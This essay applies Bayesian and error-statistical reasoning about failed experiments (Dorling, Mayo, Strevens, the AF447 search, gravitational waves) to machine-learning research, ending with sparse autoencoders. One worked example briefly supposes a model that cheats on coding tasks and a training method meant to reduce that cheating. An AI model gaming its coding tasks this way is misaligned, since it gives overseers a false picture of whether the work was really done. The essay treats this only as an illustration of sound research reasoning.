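A failed experiment should lower confidence in the idea only slightly if the setup was doubtful, but it comes close to refuting the idea if the setup was trusted. The chance of success predicted beforehand helps show whether blaming the setup is an excuse. A researcher whose confidence falls only from 0.5 to 0.44, because the setup was never likely to work, should have expected a 10% chance of success. If the researcher predicted a higher chance when planning the experiment, they need to explain what has changed.

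The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

```
odds(C) after failure = odds(C) before × (1 − P(S))
```

So a failure multiplies the odds on the core idea by the probability that the setup was inadequate, 1 − P(S). If P(S) is 0.6, even odds become 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

The failure also lowers confidence in the setup, because a bad setup could explain it. If the researchers then find a bug that would have hidden any gain, the probability of C returns to 0.5 but goes no higher, because an experiment that was bound to fail is no evidence for or against the method. If they instead find that the setup was adequate, the probability of C drops to zero.

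P(S) is hard to estimate. OpenAI's midtraining experiment relied on at least seven auxiliary hypotheses. If each had an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that all seven were true would be 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and the failure would lower confidence in the core idea from 0.5 to 0.34. If each had a probability of 0.99, P(S) would be 0.93 and the failure would lower that confidence to 0.06. Small differences in confidence about each part therefore make a large difference to confidence in the core idea. Anyone can also make a setup look weak by dividing it into more parts and giving each a probability of 0.9. It is safer to estimate P(S) for the setup as a whole, for instance from how often similar setups have detected effects known to be real.

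The formula also leaves out chance. Suppose an adequate setup misses a real effect one time in five, and a gain appears by luck one time in twenty when there is no effect to find. With an even prior and P(S) at 0.6, the posterior is then 0.34 instead of 0.29. The increase comes from the missed effects; lucky gains alone would leave the posterior at 0.29, because they reduce the probability of failure by the same proportion whether or not the core idea is right.

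### Newton's theory and the Moon

In the simplest case, an experiment is certain to fail if the core idea is wrong. That assumption is too strict for many scientific theories, because a result that counts against a theory can be one its rivals can't explain either. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked out how far confidence should fall in such cases.

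Let r be the share of rival theories, weighted by how probable each one is, that predict the failure even if the setup was sound. Dorling assumes that if the setup was unsound, the observed result has the same probability, k, whether or not the core idea is right. If the setup was sound and the core idea is wrong, the result has probability r × k. Then:

```
P(F|C)     = k(1 − P(S))
P(F|not C) = k(1 − P(S)) + r × k × P(S)

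odds(C) after = odds(C) / (1 + r × odds(S))
odds(S) after = odds(S) × r × P(not C)
```

Dividing the first line by the second removes k and gives the third. If r is 1, the formula for C reduces to the one for the simplest case. If r is close to zero, the failure hardly affects C, however much anyone trusted the setup.

Dorling's main example is the Moon, which appeared to be slowly speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists hailed a triumph. Later Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. Once he had corrected it, the theory no longer gave the observed rate. Scientists regarded this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up an auxiliary hypothesis they had previously found plausible, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation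 were too weak to matter. (Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if it slows down, the Moon appears to speed up.)

This looks like dogmatism, but Dorling argues that it was what the evidence required. He puts a typical scientist's prior at 0.9 for the relevant part of Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary hypothesis. For r he takes 1/50, because almost every serious rival to Newton had as much trouble with the Moon. Theories whose equations work the same forwards and backwards in time predict no long-term speeding-up. The exceptions, such as theories in which gravity takes time to travel, tended to predict an effect far too large. The calculation is then:

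```
odds(C) = 9      9 / (1 + 1.5/50) = 9 / 1.03 = 8.74    probability 0.897
odds(S) = 1.5    1.5 × 1/50 × 0.1 = 0.003              probability 0.003
```

Newton's theory loses almost nothing, and the auxiliary hypothesis collapses.

The theory keeps most of its probability even if it starts out less probable than the auxiliary hypothesis. When Dorling exchanges the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary hypothesis falls to 0.07. He concludes that it is a mistake to expect the more probable member of a refuted conjunction to lose less. How well the alternatives to each member explain the result matters far more. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that one can reverse Dorling's calculation and blame the theory instead. That works if one exchanges all the numbers, including those for how well the alternatives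 explain the result, but not if one exchanges only the priors.

The precision of the prediction doesn't affect this result, because it changes only k, but it does matter when a prediction succeeds. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on Dorling's work, reports his estimate that the apparent success, while Laplace's calculation still seemed correct, would have raised the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.996. That multiplies its odds by about 30, whereas the later refutation divided them by 1.03. On these numbers, one success outweighs more than a hundred such refutations, provided each involves a new auxiliary hypothesis.

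### Why a training method lacks Newton's protection

The core idea behind a machine learning experiment is often that a method helps. The rival idea is that it does not help, and if that is true, a sound experiment should show no gain. So r is close to 1 and far above 1/50, though it is not exactly 1 because a useless method sometimes comes out ahead by luck.

The difference is large, as Dorling's lunar priors show when r is changed:

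| P(C) before | P(S) before | r | P(C) after | P(S) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When r is 1, failure lowers confidence more in the less probable hypothesis, as intuition suggests. A researcher who blames the setup for a method's failure therefore can't appeal to how astronomers treated Newton's theory. They need a reason to doubt this particular setup, or strong earlier evidence for the method.

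In a 1979 paper quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, Dorling allows a relaxed attitude to refutations only if the theory is much more likely than not and no plausible rival readily explains the result. He thinks Marx's theory fails the second condition. It predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect. Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis therefore could not save Marx's theory from serious damage.

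A physics experiment that found no effect is a closer parallel to a training method that produced no gain. Quantum theory predicts certain correlations between measurements on pairs of particles. Local hidden-variable theories, on which the particles carry definite properties and cannot influence each other at a distance, rule those correlations out. Richard Holt looked for them and found none. An insensitive apparatus would also have found none, whichever theory was true, so r is 1. Dorling supposes that Holt gave quantum theory a prior probability of 0.45 and gave 0.8 to the apparatus being sensitive enough. The failure multiplies the odds on quantum theory by 0.2, lowering its probability to 0.14.

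The result also lowers the probability that the apparatus was sensitive enough, from 0.8 to 0.69. Dorling suggests that Holt did not publish the result, even though it was probably what he had hoped to find, because a chance of more than 30% that the apparatus had missed the correlations was too high.

John Clauser then did a similar experiment and found the correlations. Dorling gives Clauser's apparatus only a 0.5 prior probability of being adequate and assumes a 1% chance that random fluctuations would produce the result. Even so, the result raises the probability of quantum theory from 0.14 to 0.89. The probability that Holt's apparatus was adequate falls to about 0.09 (Dorling gives 7%). One tentative success with the less trusted apparatus outweighed a careful failure because an apparatus could easily miss the correlations but was very unlikely to produce them by accident.

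In machine learning, that last assumption is often wrong, because a weak baseline can make a useless method appear to win. If the chance of a spurious positive result had been 30% instead of 1%, Clauser's experiment would have raised the probability of quantum theory only to 0.26. When one team reports a gain and another reports none, the weight each report deserves depends on which error would have been easier to make. The report of success deserves more weight only if its baseline was good.

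Some core ideas in alignment research are broader than "this method helps". For example, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions among their internal activations could inspire many tools for reading or changing what a model does. If one such tool fails, r may be well below 1, because the tool might be expected to work even if the broad claim is false. Concepts might be curved regions that a direction approximates well enough for that particular test. With an even prior, P(S) at 0.6 and r at 0.2, the failure lowers confidence in the broad claim only to 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the claim that the tool helps.

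This protection also limits how much a success can support the claim. If 80% of the rivals, by weight, also predict that the tool will succeed, a success raises confidence in the claim only to 0.56. Newton's theory was in a better position, because its rivals had trouble explaining the Moon's behaviour whichever way the calculation came out. An experiment with only two possible results, a gain or no gain, can't give a theory that advantage, because rivals that don't predict the failure must predict the success. So anyone who counts a tool's successes as strong evidence for a broad claim about representation can't dismiss its failures as irrelevant to that claim.

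### Failed predictions that raise confidence

So far the only relevant fact about a failed experiment has been that the prediction was wrong. But what the researchers observed instead may also be informative. Let F now stand for the particular result they obtained. If the setup was flawed, that result may be easier to explain when the core idea is right than when it is wrong. *Methodology*, a book chapter that restates Dorling's analysis, adds a factor t for this:

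```
t = P(F | C and not S) / P(F | not C and not S)

odds(C) after = odds(C) × t / (1 + r × odds(S))
```

The ratio r is the probability of the observed result if the core idea is wrong and the setup is sound, divided by its probability if the core idea is wrong and the setup is unsound. So far we have assumed that t is 1. If t is larger than 1 + r × odds(S), the wrong prediction makes the core idea more probable.

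A moderate t reduces the loss of confidence in the core idea but doesn't prevent it. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout blamed the measurements. *The Duhem Problem* describes an analysis by the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who started with a probability of 0.9 for Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 for the accuracy of the measurements. The chlorine result lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. Their figures imply an r of 1 and a t of 2, so with imperfect measurements a value so close to 36 was twice as likely if Prout was right. With a t of 1, the probability of the hypothesis would have dropped to 0.78. Prout turned out to be wrong, so a Bayesian calculation can show that it is reasonable, given certain priors, to keep believing a hypothesis that is false.

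Dorling's example of a failure that raised confidence is an experiment by Albert Einstein and W. J. de Haas. They were testing André-Marie Ampère's idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If so, changing the magnetization of a hanging iron bar should make it twist by a predictable amount. In Dorling's account, the bar did twist, but the measured value was wrong by a factor of two. The calculation was so simple, and outside disturbances so hard to imagine, that S had odds of at least 1,000 to 1.

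By the earlier formulas, a failure with such a trusted setup should have been fatal to Ampère's idea, but without circulating currents the bar had no reason to twist by anything like that amount. Suppose that the probability of the observed value was 1 in 100,000 if the idea was wrong, whether or not some unknown cause was at work, and close to 1 if the idea was right and such a cause existed. Then t is 100,000 and r is 1, so the odds on the idea are multiplied by 100,000/1,001, or about 100. If the first probability had been 1 in 1,000, the odds would have barely changed. Physicists took the result as strong support and left the factor of two as a puzzle, which relativistic quantum mechanics later solved.

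Dorling's history needs a correction. *The Ampère Museum's Hidden Treasure*, in Europhysics News, recounts that Einstein and de Haas reported the value they had predicted. Later experiments gave twice that value. The argument still works if applied to those later measurements, but the original experiment illustrates a different problem, a prediction that seemed to succeed when it should have failed.

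The same reasoning applies to partial successes in machine learning. Suppose a team expects a training method to halve the rate at which a model cheats on coding tasks, but the rate falls by only a fifth. A fall of about this size might have a probability of 0.3 if the method works but the setup was inadequate (too little data, perhaps), and 0.02 if the method does nothing. With an even prior and P(S) at 0.6, the probability of the result is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if the core idea is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. The odds on C become 6 to 1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86 even though the prediction failed. If the rate had not changed at all, the probability of C would have fallen to about 0.29.

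An experiment can't raise confidence in an idea under every possible result. If a fall of a fifth counts in favour of the method, some other possible result has to count against it. It helps to write down in advance which results would count against the method, since almost any number can look like a partial success after the experiment.

### Repeated failures with a shared flaw

Five failures seem to count against a method more than one does, but how much more depends on what the experiments share. If the five setups had nothing in common, each failure would multiply the odds on the core idea by the same factor. But experiments often share software, a model family or a metric, as several of the mixed-policy comparisons shared the DeepSpeed error. If a shared part is inadequate, all the experiments fail together, and the fifth failure adds little evidence to the first four.

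Let s be the probability that the shared part is adequate. Let q be the probability that the rest of the setup, which the researchers choose afresh each time, is adequate in any one experiment. If the core idea is right, n experiments can all fail in two ways. With probability 1 − s, the shared part is inadequate and failure is certain. With probability s, the shared part is adequate, and each experiment then fails with probability 1 − q. So:

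```
P(n failures|C) = (1 − s) + s(1 − q)^n
```

If the core idea is wrong, all n experiments are certain to fail, so the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this quantity. Take an even prior, s = 0.7 and q = 0.5. For five failures the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.031, or 0.322, and the posterior is 0.322/1.322, or 0.24. If the researchers had instead chosen the shared part afresh each time, every experiment would have had its own 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of an adequate setup, and the probability of n failures would have been 0.65 to the power n. The two cases soon diverge:

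| Number of failures | P(C), same shared part throughout | P(C), shared part chosen afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

With the same shared part, no number of failures can bring the probability below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. This floor depends on s, and raising s to 0.95 would lower it to about 0.05. The value of q affects only how quickly the probability approaches the floor. If q were 0.9, two failures would bring the probability close to it.

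The formula treats each part of a setup as either entirely shared or entirely fresh. In practice, two teams may share a metric while a third shares only their software. *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (Hartmann, 2024) notes that Bayesian networks, diagrams showing which probabilities depend on which, can represent tests with several auxiliary hypotheses. These networks require more estimates, but the floor remains as long as something common to all the experiments could have made them fail.

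The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, is a real case of this kind. After searchers failed to find the wreck in 2009 and again in 2010, the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to map where it was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the analysts multiplied each possible location's probability by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. The same rule multiplies the odds on a core idea by the probability that the setup was inadequate.

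In the first failure, aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. The analysts had treated each leg of each flight as an independent chance to see something, an assumption that made so long a failure improbable. They therefore gave a probability of 0.7 that the search had been ineffective for most of that time for some unknown reason. For each location, the probability of failure became 0.7 plus 0.3 times the probability that every flight and ship had missed the debris, which is the formula for shared flaws with s equal to 0.3.

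The next search was for the two acoustic beacons attached to the flight recorders. Ships towed listening equipment along paths that should have given them a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. From earlier crashes, Stone and colleagues estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail together, it was 0.72. The analysts counted the second case three times as heavily as the first and arrived at an average of 0.77. Hearing nothing along a ship's path therefore reduced the weight of locations there to 0.23 of its previous value.

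Because they still doubted the beacons, they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, after a week of searching the sea floor, a new expedition found the wreck in a high-probability part of that map, in an area the ships had already covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one beacon, which gave no signal even when connected to a charged battery. The long hours of careful listening had been of little use because they all depended on a beacon that probably never worked.

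Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the team would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says the analysts would have preferred a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, which would have kept open both the possibility that the beacons were silent and the possibility that they were working but went undetected. A calculation for a training method can likewise track C and each suspect part of the setup together.

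Testing a training method differs from searching for the wreck because the searchers knew the wreck existed, so every location they ruled out made the others more probable. Researchers do not know whether there are any conditions under which the method works, so repeated failures can lower the probability that it works at all.

The formula also helps researchers decide what to do after five failures. With s = 0.7 and q = 0.5, if the core idea is right, there is a 93% chance that the shared part is faulty. A sixth experiment with the same shared part has less than a 1% chance of success, and its failure would leave the probability of C at 0.24. Replacing the shared part with an independent one of equal quality raises the chance of success to about 9%, and a failure would then lower the probability of C to 0.17.

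Reproducing a known method with the same shared part may take less work. If that showed beyond doubt that the shared part was adequate, the five earlier failures would bring the probability of C down from 0.24 to 0.03. This test is informative only if the known method needs the same things from the setup as the new one. A metric that detects a large improvement in accuracy may be too coarse to detect a small improvement in honesty.

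## Can blame be assigned when researchers start from different probabilities?

A researcher can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far a failed experiment should lower confidence in an idea, but the answer depends on the probabilities the researcher started with. Two researchers can therefore apply the theorem correctly to the same failure, and one may blame the idea while the other blames an assumption made in testing it.

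Suppose a training method shows no gain over its baseline. Before the experiment, an advocate gave the method's core idea a probability of 0.9 and the adequacy of the setup a probability of 0.5. A sceptic gave the idea 0.2 and trusted the setup. Both agree that the experiment would have succeeded if and only if the idea was right and the setup was adequate.

| | P(C) before | P(S) before | P(C) after | P(S) after |
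|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The advocate is now nearly certain that the setup was inadequate, and the sceptic is nearly certain that the idea is wrong. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, compares this kind of analysis to a homework problem in which the student is given any verdict about blame and has to find starting probabilities that lead to it. Solving the problem shows that someone could reasonably have reached the verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

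More failures may bring the two closer. If each new experiment has a fresh setup that the advocate thinks has an even chance of being inadequate, every failure halves the advocate's odds on the idea, and after four failures the advocate also thinks it is probably wrong. But if the advocate's doubts are all about a metric that every experiment shares, later failures leave the advocate's probability at 0.82. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, people who start from different probabilities will agree in the long run. Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, defends the Bayesian approach but warns against relying on these theorems, because they describe a limit and guarantee nothing after any finite amount of evidence.

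### How much a bare failure shows

Strevens (2001) argues in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* that Dorling's solution, the standard Bayesian one, begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's formula requires judging how probable the observed result would be if the core idea were wrong. Someone who doubts that an experiment can bear on a single hypothesis has no reason to accept that probability.

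Strevens instead isolates one piece of news from everything else the result reveals. Whatever else researchers learn from a failed experiment, they learn that C and S are not both true. The effect of that news alone is:

```
P(C | not (C and S)) = P(C) × (1 − P(S|C)) / (1 − P(C) × P(S|C))

or, in odds:   odds(C) after = odds(C) before × (1 − P(S|C))
```

Here P(S|C) is the probability that the setup is adequate, given that the core idea is right. If C and S are independent, it equals P(S), and the formula gives the same answer as the simplest Bayesian calculation, in which the only possible results are success and failure.

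The multiplier, 1 − P(S|C), does not contain P(C). So if the advocate and the sceptic agree on the setup, they also agree on how strongly the failure counts against the idea, however much they disagree about the idea itself. If both give the setup a probability of 0.9, the failure divides each person's odds on the idea by ten. The advocate's probability for the idea drops from 0.9 to 0.47, and the sceptic's from 0.2 to 0.02. Their remaining disagreement comes entirely from their different starting probabilities.

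Most results reveal more than the bare fact of failure. The full Bayesian answer multiplies the odds by one more term:

```
odds(C) after = odds(C) before × (1 − P(S|C)) × P(F | C and not S) / P(F | not C)
```

The fraction at the end compares how likely the observed result would be if the idea were correct but the setup were bad, and how likely it would be if the idea were wrong. If the result is no gain at all, and both cases were certain to produce it, the fraction is 1 and the two answers agree.

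The way an experiment fails can be evidence beyond the fact that it failed. In the earlier example, a training method should have halved a model's cheating but lowered it by only a fifth. Learning only that the experiment failed lowers the probability of the idea from 0.5 to 0.29. Learning the size of the fall then raises it to 0.86, because a failed experiment is 15 times as likely to produce that fall if the idea is true (0.3) as if it is false (0.02). Most of the evidence comes from this ratio, but researchers may disagree about it, since a sceptic might think a useless method much more likely to produce such a fall.

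Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that treating a failure as if it revealed only "not both" simplifies Duhem's problem too much, and much more than it seems to. Strevens defended the treatment in a reply the same year.

In the case of the Moon, the simplified formula uses only the fact that the prediction failed, and would lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling's full calculation hardly lowers it, because Newton's rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. The simplified formula also can't represent a failed prediction that supports the idea, since its multiplier is never greater than 1. But when a training method shows no gain at all, the missing fraction is usually close to 1, so the simplified formula leaves out little.

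### When the idea and the setup share a history

As Strevens recognized, C and S are rarely independent in a long-running research programme. If researchers have used the same metric throughout, they believe the idea partly because of the metric's earlier readings. If the metric proves faulty, those earlier successes lose their value as evidence too.

Suppose the core idea has a 0.5 probability of being right and the metric has a 0.8 probability of being sound. In a small trial, a sound metric would show a gain nine times in ten if the idea is right and one time in ten if it is wrong. A faulty metric would show a gain half the time either way. The trial shows a gain, which raises the probability of the idea to 0.82. A larger experiment with the same metric then fails, although it was certain to succeed if the idea was right and the metric was sound.

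The recent failure lowers the advocate's probability for the idea from 0.82 to 0.36. Treating the idea and the metric as independent would give 0.48, which is too high because the earlier success linked them, raising P(S|C) from 0.8 to 0.88. Proof that the metric was faulty would return the idea to 0.5 rather than 0.82, because it would explain the recent failure but also make the earlier success worthless as evidence.

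An advocate who blames a metric, a dataset or a piece of software for a failure therefore has to say which earlier successes depended on it. Something new to the failed experiment, such as a larger model, is easier to blame because no earlier success depended on it.

### Testing each suspect separately

Mayo would assign blame without giving hypotheses probabilities. In Mayo's approach, error statistics, probability describes how reliably a test exposes errors. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. "The setup was at fault" is a hypothesis too, so researchers should accept it only after it passes a check that doesn't depend on their opinion of the core idea and that would probably have exposed it if it were false.

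Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take the patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without first listing every other illness that causes the same symptoms, let alone estimating how probable each one is.

In the chapter that criticizes Dorling, Mayo also distinguishes between having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary hypothesis and merely not having ruled it out. Nobody had severely tested the assumption about tidal friction, so astronomers could not blame Newton's theory for the wrong prediction about the Moon. But the wrong prediction alone did not prove that tidal friction was responsible, although Dorling's calculation makes that conclusion almost certain. On this view, researchers do not have to blame any hypothesis until someone has found positive grounds for doing so.

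In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, most of the auxiliary hypotheses remain unchecked, so Mayo's standard does not yet justify blaming either the idea or the setup. By contrast, Limozin and colleagues had positive grounds to blame software errors for a weak baseline. When they corrected the errors, the baseline's score rose to about the level that independent software gave. Such a rise would have been very unlikely if the errors had been harmless, so even someone who had always preferred the rival methods has to accept that the errors weakened the baseline.

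Mayo's main historical example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that starlight passing near the Sun bent by about the amount Einstein had predicted, twice what Newton's theory allowed. Newton's defenders spent about three years proposing other causes. They suggested, for example, that air cooled by the Moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics replied that this required a sharp drop in temperature that no one had observed, and that even under more favourable assumptions the effect would have been far too small.

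Oliver Lodge, another defender, wanted Newton to be right because he hoped to communicate with a dead son through the ether, the medium thought to fill space. According to Mayo, someone with Lodge's convictions could use Bayes' theorem to become almost certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. But Lodge's fellow physicists asked whether each proposed cause could have produced the measurements, and did not count the strength of his convictions as evidence.

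An explanation can also fit the data perfectly without having passed a severe test. Mayo imagines a study that finds no extra lung cancer among people exposed to some substance. A researcher still convinced of the danger might discover that the exposed group took more vitamins, or might search other health records until one shows an increase. Such a search would probably find something even if the substance were harmless. If a useless training method has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one metric, it has a 64% chance of appearing to help on at least one of twenty independent metrics. A gain that researchers found only by searching after the main test failed is therefore weak evidence that the original metric was to blame.

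*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a related view in the tradition of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. It argues that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to separate tests, and that Popper's approach is as good as the Bayesian one on this point.

### The Bayesian answer to Mayo

Howson replies that passing a severe test does not make a hypothesis probable. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people in a population have a disease. A test for it is never positive for healthy people, but it is wrongly negative for 5% of sick people. When someone tests negative, the hypothesis that this person is healthy has passed a test it would have failed 95% of the time if it were false. But in a population of 100,000, the test is negative for all 100 healthy people and about 4,995 sick people, so someone who tests negative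 has only about a 2% chance of being healthy.

The same arithmetic applies to a check for faulty software, where the probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how common the fault is as well as on how good the check is. If a check detects every instance of a fault but raises a false alarm in 5% of sound programs, about 2% of its alarms are genuine when one program in 1,000 has the fault, and about 95% are genuine when half of all programs have it.

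Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers by replacing the disease with a lack of readiness for college. Students who are ready always pass an admissions test, and those who are not ready pass 5% of the time. Mary passes. If only one student in 1,000 in her group is ready, Howson's calculation makes it 98% probable that she is not, so she is judged not ready whether she passes or fails. If half her group were ready, the same score would make it about 95% probable that she is ready. Mayo objects that this gives Mary no chance to show what she can do, and argues that her score should count as evidence about her, regardless of how many students in her group are ready.

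Mayo acknowledges that she and Howson have different aims. Howson wants to know how probable a hypothesis is, while Mayo wants to know whether the evidence has ruled out a particular mistake. Mayo's example is appealing partly because it seems unfair to judge a student by her neighbours. Nobody owes software that kind of fairness, and if a fault is common in similar programs, researchers have good reason to suspect it in this one.

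But Howson's example also has a known frequency, which disputes about ideas lack. Someone could count how many people in the population are ill, or how many published training runs had a given bug. There is no comparable population of core ideas to count, so the advocate's 0.9 and the sceptic's 0.2 remain personal judgements. Howson accepts this, arguing that evidence never fully determines which theory is true and that an honest method should make the remaining uncertainty explicit. Mayo replies that other people's degrees of belief are of little use unless we can tell whether they are warranted.

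For a failed training method, this suggests treating P(S) and P(C) differently. Researchers who disagree about the idea can still accept the same estimate of P(S), because counts of past faults and direct checks can both support it. They can then also agree on the multiplier 1 − P(S|C), as long as the idea and the setup have no shared history. They will still disagree about P(C), and analyzing the failure is unlikely to settle that.

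### Judging a setup by its result

The advocate's confidence in the setup fell from 0.5 to 0.09 only because the experiment did not give the result the advocate expected. Nobody had examined the setup itself. The sociologist Harry Collins found physicists reasoning this way during the early search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector works, one has to know whether there are waves for it to detect, and finding that out requires a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

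In machine learning, the regress appears when a method's supporters judge any run competent if it shows a gain and badly tuned if it doesn't. Critics reason in the same circular way if they attribute every gain to a weak baseline.

A known positive result can break the circle if both sides accept it for reasons that do not depend on the disputed idea. For example, the training technique SDPO had already worked for others, so even a reader with no opinion about it could blame the failure on Claude Fable 5.1's attempt rather than on the technique. But the known result has to resemble the disputed one. The physicists tested their detectors with artificial pulses of energy, and Weber argued that real waves might have a different form. Collins concluded that calibration works only as long as people agree that the substitute is similar enough.

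That kind of reply is always available, and Mayo responds by shifting the burden of proof. If a suspected cause has had a very good chance to show its effect but has not, anyone who still blames it must show that their way of rescuing the hypothesis is reliable. This is reasonable when the objection is a bare possibility, but it would be too strict if someone could point to a specific difference known to matter.

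Evidence of a fault can also break the circle if it predates the result. In 1919 one set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, gave roughly the Newtonian value. Arthur Eddington, who favoured Einstein, set those photographs aside, but the observers had noted a fault in them before measuring the deflection. Mayo quotes their notes from 3 a.m. on the night after the eclipse, when they developed some of the plates and saw a serious change of focus. They blamed the Sun's heat, which had made a mirror expand unevenly. To calculate the deflection, astronomers needed to know the change of focus to within 0.03 millimetres, and these plates did not allow that. Some scientists remained unconvinced, but most of Newton's defenders, who had reason to object, could find no fault with the argument.

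OpenAI's midtraining experiment included no known positive result, so the regress still applies to its agent tests. Someone who believes that stories shape behaviour can attribute the flat scores to insensitive tests, while a doubter can conclude that the stories had no effect.

### What each solution adds to logic

In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) separate two problems that philosophers often discuss as one. In the logical form, people know only that a hypothesis and its auxiliaries together led to a false prediction. Duhem was right that this form has no solution. In the epistemic form, people also know something about how well each hypothesis is supported, and scientists solve such problems every day. Dietrich and Honenberger find that philosophers who offer a solution generally use this kind of information, and they propose judging each solution by how much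 of the relevant information it can use.

Duhem's appeal to good sense does badly by this standard. Dietrich and Honenberger argue that each version either fails to guide a choice or gives no reason to think the choice will be correct. For example, Duhem praised impartiality, but an impartial person who knew only that the prediction had failed would presumably suspend judgement.

Dietrich and Honenberger think more highly of a method that the philosopher Lindley Darden developed from Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor. The researcher first reproduces the unexpected result, then identifies which parts of the theory produced the prediction, proposes changes to them and assesses the alternatives. Dietrich and Honenberger mainly criticize Darden for looking for the fault in the theory and paying too little attention to errors in the experiment. Duhem's problem affects even the first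 step, because several laboratories can reproduce a result caused by a fault they all share.

Darden's example is an experiment on mice that Lucien Cuénot reported in 1905. Yellow coats were dominant, so under Mendel's theory of inheritance, crosses between hybrid yellow mice should have produced three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. Cuénot counted about 2.55, and could not find any yellow mice that bred true. He suggested that germ cells carrying the yellow factor avoid combining with each other. Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed that germ cells are never purely of one type. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little blamed the unstated assumption that all offspring are equally likely to survive. They thought that embryos died if they inherited the yellow factor from both parents. All three proposals were attempts to explain the same ratio, but Castle and Little could also point to Cuénot's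 litters, which were smaller than usual, as would be expected if some embryos died but not if germ cells merely combined in different pairs.

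## Why did sparse autoencoders do worse than simple probes?

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for interpreting a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In 2025 two teams found that probes, a much simpler tool, usually did better at a practical task. Researchers have since checked many possible reasons, including the training data, the design of the autoencoders, the benchmarks and the choice of task.

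### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts than neurons and stores each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Any one text involves only a few concepts, so each list of activations should be a sum of just a few of these many directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find those directions.

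Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder turns x into a longer list, z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild x:

```
encoder:   z  = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:   x' = W_dec z + b_dec
loss:      |x - x'|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)
```

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b, while f sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. These directions are the SAE's dictionary. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild x from few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some designs drop the second term and instead cap the number of active features. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, x has 2,304 entries, and a large SAE might have 73,728 features with about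 160 active at once.

This training needs no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it, and many features seem to match recognizable concepts. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them.

### What the researchers expected

One indirect way to test SAEs is to see whether they help with a task that people care about for other reasons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this kind of test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They reasoned that if SAEs would one day be good enough for ambitious uses, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible.

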